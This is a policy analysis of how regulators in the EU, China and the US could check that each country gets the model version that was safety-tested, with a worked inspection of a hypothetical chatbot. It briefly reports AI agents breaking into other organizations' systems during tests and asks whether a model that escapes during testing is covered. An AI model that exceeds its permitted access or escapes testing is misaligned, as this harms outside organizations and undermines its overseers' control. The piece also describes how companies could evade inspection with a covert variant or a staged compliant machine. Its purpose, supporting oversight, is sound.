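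Ordinary regional retuning falls far below this threshold. Retuning a model with 70 billion weights on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The threshold is about 1.6 million times as high. A ministry could therefore weaken a flagship model's refusals without becoming responsible for it as a model provider, although other parts of the Act might apply to the ministry's product.

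### The power to look inside

The AI Office can evaluate a model to resolve compliance questions that a company's documents leave open, or to investigate a systemic risk (European Commission's *Article 92*). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, specifies what the Office can request, including the weights, the source code, the machines that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the system while it runs. The Commission can demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also set a minimum connection speed, so that a company can't comply by providing an interface too slow for testing.

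With this access, an official could hash the weights on a server that handles French traffic and compare the result with the tested file's hash. The regulation doesn't mention attestation. The Commission could probably request it as one of the "technical means", but a company whose hardware can't produce attestations might object that the law doesn't oblige it to buy new machines.

It is less clear whether the Commission could examine a version sold only in Brazil. The Act applies to models that a company places on the EU market. The Commission could argue that the Brazilian version is legally the same model, since the company's own retuning doesn't create a new one. The company could reply that Europeans can't use that version and that it poses no risk to them. Only the EU's Court of Justice could settle the question. Until then, the Commission would have a stronger case if it needed the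 Brazilian version to explain something it had found in the European one.

The main amendments so far leave this power intact. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, starting December 2, 2026. The ban applies across the EU, so Grok's owner has less reason to vary its image rules between member states.

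### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office prefers to start with informal talks about compliance, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. But on August 24, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, it sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 recipients, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), although the Commission did not publish a full list. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

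OpenAI and Anthropic later received further questions about AI agents that had broken into other organizations' systems during tests that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal proceedings could open in December or January. The Commission has confirmed on the record only that it is assessing the replies.

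The dispute also matters for regional versions because it concerns which models the Act covers. The Act exempts models used for research before their release, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) asks whether it covers a model that escapes during testing. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that models a company never releases to the public may still fall under the Act. If the Commission succeeds with that argument, companies will find it harder to keep a foreign version out of an inspection just because they don't sell it in Europe.

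Nothing public suggests that the AI Office has checked whether a European version matches a tested one. At a press briefing on September 11, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". But it would not say which model versions are available in the EU, according to the German news site heise (cited in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission may know but prefer not to say, or it may not have a complete list.

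### China's filing and test

In China, services that could influence public opinion must file with the authorities and pass a test before release. Companies had filed 663 models by December 1, 2025, according to *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations* (Cui, Fang and colleagues, 2026).

A technical standard from February 2024 describes the test. The company prepares at least 2,000 questions covering risks that range from discrimination to violations of "core socialist values". It puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a company can't pass by blocking everything. A national standard with largely similar requirements replaced it in November 2025.

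The 2024 standard also requires companies to repeat the assessment themselves after a major update, and to use only filed models if they build on someone else's model. China therefore places more requirements on a particular version before release than the US does. However, the assessment is based on the model's answers, and two different sets of weights can both give acceptable ones.

Cui and colleagues' results show that inspectors can learn little about a model's identity from a pass. The researchers put 2,303 questions based on the Chinese requirements to 20 models and used AI judges to grade the answers. Claude 4.5's answers complied 98.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3, although Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in mainland China. Some models scored well largely because they refused often. When the researchers gave models a dangerous persona and told them not to refuse,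 compliance fell from 97.0% to 90.6% for the Chinese models and from 88.6% to 61.4% for the others. Inspectors may therefore find it hard to distinguish a version retuned for China from a global one with the official type of question, and easier with prompts like these.

Under China's 2023 rules, officials can inspect an AI service, and the company must explain its training data and algorithms and give technical help. Officials could probably use this power to demand a comparison between the service in use and the version the company filed. The rules cover only services offered to the public in China, so they give officials no right to examine the version a Chinese company offers in Indonesia.

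### The United States: access, auditors and reports

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the framework works like licensing in practice, given that summer's restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether anyone checks that the released model is the one the government saw.

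On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) According to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies have to choose auditors before they know those standards. An auditor working inside a company would be well placed to compare the version tested with the version deployed in each country. But the commitments are voluntary, and the auditor may look only at what the contract covers.

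California's SB 53, binding since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a report before they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The biggest companies must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not define "substantially modified". A version retuned for Brazil might qualify, but a new system prompt probably would not. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not give California the power to test a model or enter a data centre.

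The federal government can also reach other countries' versions through export controls, which are cruder than inspection. Its June order covered foreign nationals everywhere, so it could cut off Anthropic's users in Brazil. Greenberg Traurig advised affected companies to check model names, routing and fallback behaviour, and to record when they suspended access and which model they used instead. An inspector of regional versions would want the same records from the provider.

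| Rules | What they attach to a version | Can the authority demand proof that the tested version is the served one? | Can it examine another country's version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Documentation and, for the most advanced models, a Model Report | Probably, through access to weights and servers | Disputed |
| China's filing rules | A filing and a test, with a new assessment after major updates | Probably, under general inspection powers | No |
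| US framework and Accord | Early government access and outside auditors | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees |
| California's SB 53 | A public report on new or substantially modified models | No | No |

### A worked inspection: one chatbot, two countries

Suppose a company sells a chatbot called Juniper in France and Brazil. The AI Office wants to know whether both countries get the version that passed the company's safety tests, and a Brazilian authority has agreed to help.

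The inspection starts with a register in which the company lists every version it serves, with hashes of the weights and adapters, the system prompts, the filters and their thresholds, the fallback models and the routing rules. The company declares that both countries get the same weights, and that Brazil has one extra filter for questions about candidates during elections. Inspectors can then test this declaration. If Brazilian users get different answers about malware, for example, the election filter can't be the reason.

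Next, the authorities buy ordinary accounts in both countries, with local phone numbers and payment cards, under names the company doesn't know. EU product safety law already lets inspectors buy samples under a cover identity. The AI Office has the same powers over an AI product if one company makes both the product and the model behind it, as with Juniper.

The inspectors first look for a variant that reaches only some users. If the company sends a random 1% of requests to an undeclared version, the inspectors need to send 299 requests to have a 95% chance of reaching that version at least once. This uses the same formula as for unattested machines.

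However, inspectors could receive answers from the variant without recognizing it, because most of its answers may look ordinary. If they would recognize only some of the variant's answers, they need to send many more requests.

| Share of the variant's answers that inspectors would recognize | Requests for a 95% chance of recognizing at least one |
|---|---|
| All | 299 |
| 30% | 998 |
| 10% | 2,995 |

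The inspectors' check will also flag some ordinary answers by mistake, about three in 299 requests if it flags 1% of them. The same requests return about three answers from the variant, and the inspectors recognize one of them. They would have to investigate about four flagged answers to find one real case.

The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent 1% chance of reaching the variant. If the company instead assigns the variant to 1% of accounts, all questions from one account reach the same version, so the inspectors would need 299 accounts. That takes much more work than sending 299 questions.

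### Comparing the two countries

The inspectors now test whether Juniper refuses dangerous requests equally often in France and Brazil. They make 270 comparisons, one for each combination of 45 subjects, two languages (French and Portuguese) and three channels (the website, the phone app and the API). In each comparison, they send the same requests from both countries at nearly the same time, in random order.

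At the usual 5% threshold, 270 comparisons would produce about 13.5 false alarms even if the versions were identical. A regulator who published all the alarms would accuse an honest company of more than a dozen differences. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

0.05 / 270 ≈ 0.000185

This keeps the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect. The number of requests needed per country in each comparison is roughly:

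n = k² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of dangerous requests that Juniper complies with in the two countries, and k depends on the threshold and on how reliably the inspectors want to detect the difference. Suppose the shares are 5% and 10%, and the inspectors want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the ordinary threshold, k is 2.80 and n is about 430. At the corrected threshold, k is 4.58 and n is about 1,150, so the whole inspection needs more than 620,000 requests.

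A two-round plan needs fewer requests. The inspectors first run all 270 comparisons at the ordinary threshold, which takes about 233,000 requests. They then repeat only the comparisons that raised an alarm, with 1,000 new requests per country. If 20 comparisons are repeated, the second round adds 40,000 requests. It would reduce the expected number of false alarms from 13.5 to about 0.7, while the chance of detecting the real difference stays at about 79%.

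Lipphardt and colleagues collected over 700,000 answers for a research paper, so the cost of collecting answers would not be the main obstacle. Writing the requests would take more work, since 430 different requests on each of 45 subjects add up to more than 19,000 requests in each language.

The inspectors should run the same comparison between two groups of accounts in France. If the French groups differ as much as France and Brazil do, the difference between the countries probably has a cause other than location, such as an experiment the company is running on its users.

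Suppose one difference remains after both rounds. In the phone app, Juniper complies with malware requests in Portuguese 10% of the time in Brazil and 5% in France. The inspectors then use Brazilian accounts from Paris and French accounts from São Paulo. If the higher rate appears with the Brazilian accounts in Paris, the company is probably choosing a version by where the customer registered. If it appears with the French accounts in São Paulo, the routing or the data centre is a more likely cause.

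### From questions to records to machines

The AI Office now has a specific, repeatable difference that the company's declaration doesn't explain, so it can demand records. It picks 200 saved answers from each country and asks the company which weights, instructions and filters produced them. The company could invent the records, but that would be harder if it had sent the regulator a hash of its logs every day since the inspection began.

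The records may explain the mismatch. For example, a failed update may have left the Brazilian app with last month's malware filter. The company would have to correct the fault and its entry in the register, but nobody would have reason to suspect deception.

If the explanation doesn't match the answers, the inspectors can ask for access to the servers. They hash the weights and adapters on machines that handle Brazilian traffic, compare the filters and instructions with the register, and rerun the saved requests. They also ask for attestations linked to answers that ordinary accounts receive after the visit, so the company can't set up a compliant machine just for the inspection. If the servers are in São Paulo, the AI Office can legally require access, but it would need Brazil's help to send officials to inspect them in person.

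The 2026 regulation lets the Commission require a company to switch off any logging of the Commission's access, which keeps the company from learning the test questions. But those logs might also be the only record of which version answered, so the inspectors should save every answer and, where possible, an attestation with it. Even without logs, the company can tell that the Commission is asking because it set up the official connection itself, so only the ordinary accounts can show what customers get.

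### Cooperation, whistleblowers and penalties

Two authorities can cooperate without exchanging a company's secrets. Each can ask the company for a hash of the weights it serves in that authority's country, and the two can then compare hashes. Matching hashes are weaker evidence than differing ones, because the company could give both authorities the same hash and serve something else. The authorities can also share test questions and saved answers, since these come from their own accounts.

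Governments have not always cooperated. News.at's *EU-Kommission prüft Folgen von KI-Beschränkung für Anthropic* (2026) reports that, after the US order of June 12 cut off European users, the Commission examined the practical consequences and said that such measures should not discriminate against partners. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, complains in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that the EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking Anthropic for access to Mythos. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office to seek close collaboration with other jurisdictions and to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. An inspection of the size described here would occupy a large part of such a unit.

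A report from an employee could make much of this work unnecessary. The people who write a company's routing rules know whether Brazil gets its own version, and the Volkswagen deception ended when one employee ignored the company's script and told regulators. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a channel for companies that build on others' models, according to Mätzler. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks and requires the largest developers to let them report anonymously inside the company. Scher and Thiergart point out that whistleblower programmes and interviews have strong precedents in other fields. But employees can report only what they know, and if retuning a model for Portuguese weakened its refusals, nobody may have noticed.

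In the EU, a provider that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies if it refuses access or gives misleading information. The Commission could therefore punish a false entry in Juniper's documentation without proving that the Brazilian version was dangerous. The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step in the investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court. The company gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

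In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a violation. SB 53's penalties are limited to $1 million per violation, while the maximum EU fine for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would be $1.5 billion.

None of these penalties works well against open weights. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours in January 2025, according to CEPS, but anyone could still download the weights. CEPS proposes legal duties for the platforms that distribute such files. A platform could at least publish each file's hash and record which model it came from, although people could still copy the file elsewhere.

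### What providers object to

Companies have good reason to keep their weights and system prompts from competitors. The EU rules bind outside experts to secrecy and require the Commission to examine their independence, including any contracts with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. A company can object to an expert on these grounds. But many of the people best qualified to test advanced models have worked with the companies that make them, so a very strict reading of the independence requirement would leave few experts. The early stages of the Juniper inspection avoid the problem because they need only ordinary accounts and hashes.

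A stronger objection is that a copy of the weights in a regulator's office would be another target for thieves, and a stolen model can't be recalled. Inspectors can reduce this risk by working on the company's machines and taking away only hashes and test results. Companies could also fairly complain that switching off logs would prevent security staff from detecting intruders. The regulation allows logs to be switched off only as far as necessary to protect the evaluation, so the Commission could leave general security monitoring on and hide only the content of its requests.

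The cost of an inspection depends on how thorough it is. Comparing answers costs little relative to a leading company's budget, and attestation adds little running time on recent hardware. But a small company that has to rebuild its servers to support attestation would find the cost much harder to bear. A regulator could reserve attestation for the largest models and for cases where cheaper checks have already found a difference. That would leave out national models such as Typhoon, which may need testing just as much, but researchers can examine those directly if the weights are public.

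Frequent updates are the hardest problem. If every edited sentence in a system prompt required a new safety test, companies would delay repairs as well as risky changes. Anthropic replaced a hidden safeguard in Fable 5 within two days, and a three-week approval process would have delayed the replacement. The Code already allows lighter tests between full assessments. A regulator could require companies to register every change on the day they make it, repeat a short test after filter changes, and run the full refusal test before they release new weights or adapters. Small changes can still add up, so the regulator should also compare each version with the last one that passed a full test.

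A company may also object that it can't disclose a version because the customer is a government. If the UAE ordered a retuned ChatGPT for its officials, it might treat its instructions as a state secret. The AI Office would have little claim to see them if nobody in Europe used that version. OpenAI could still prove that the weights and adapters it serves in Europe match those it tested for Europe. That is what a European regulator mainly needs to know, and the proof would reveal nothing about the Emirati version.
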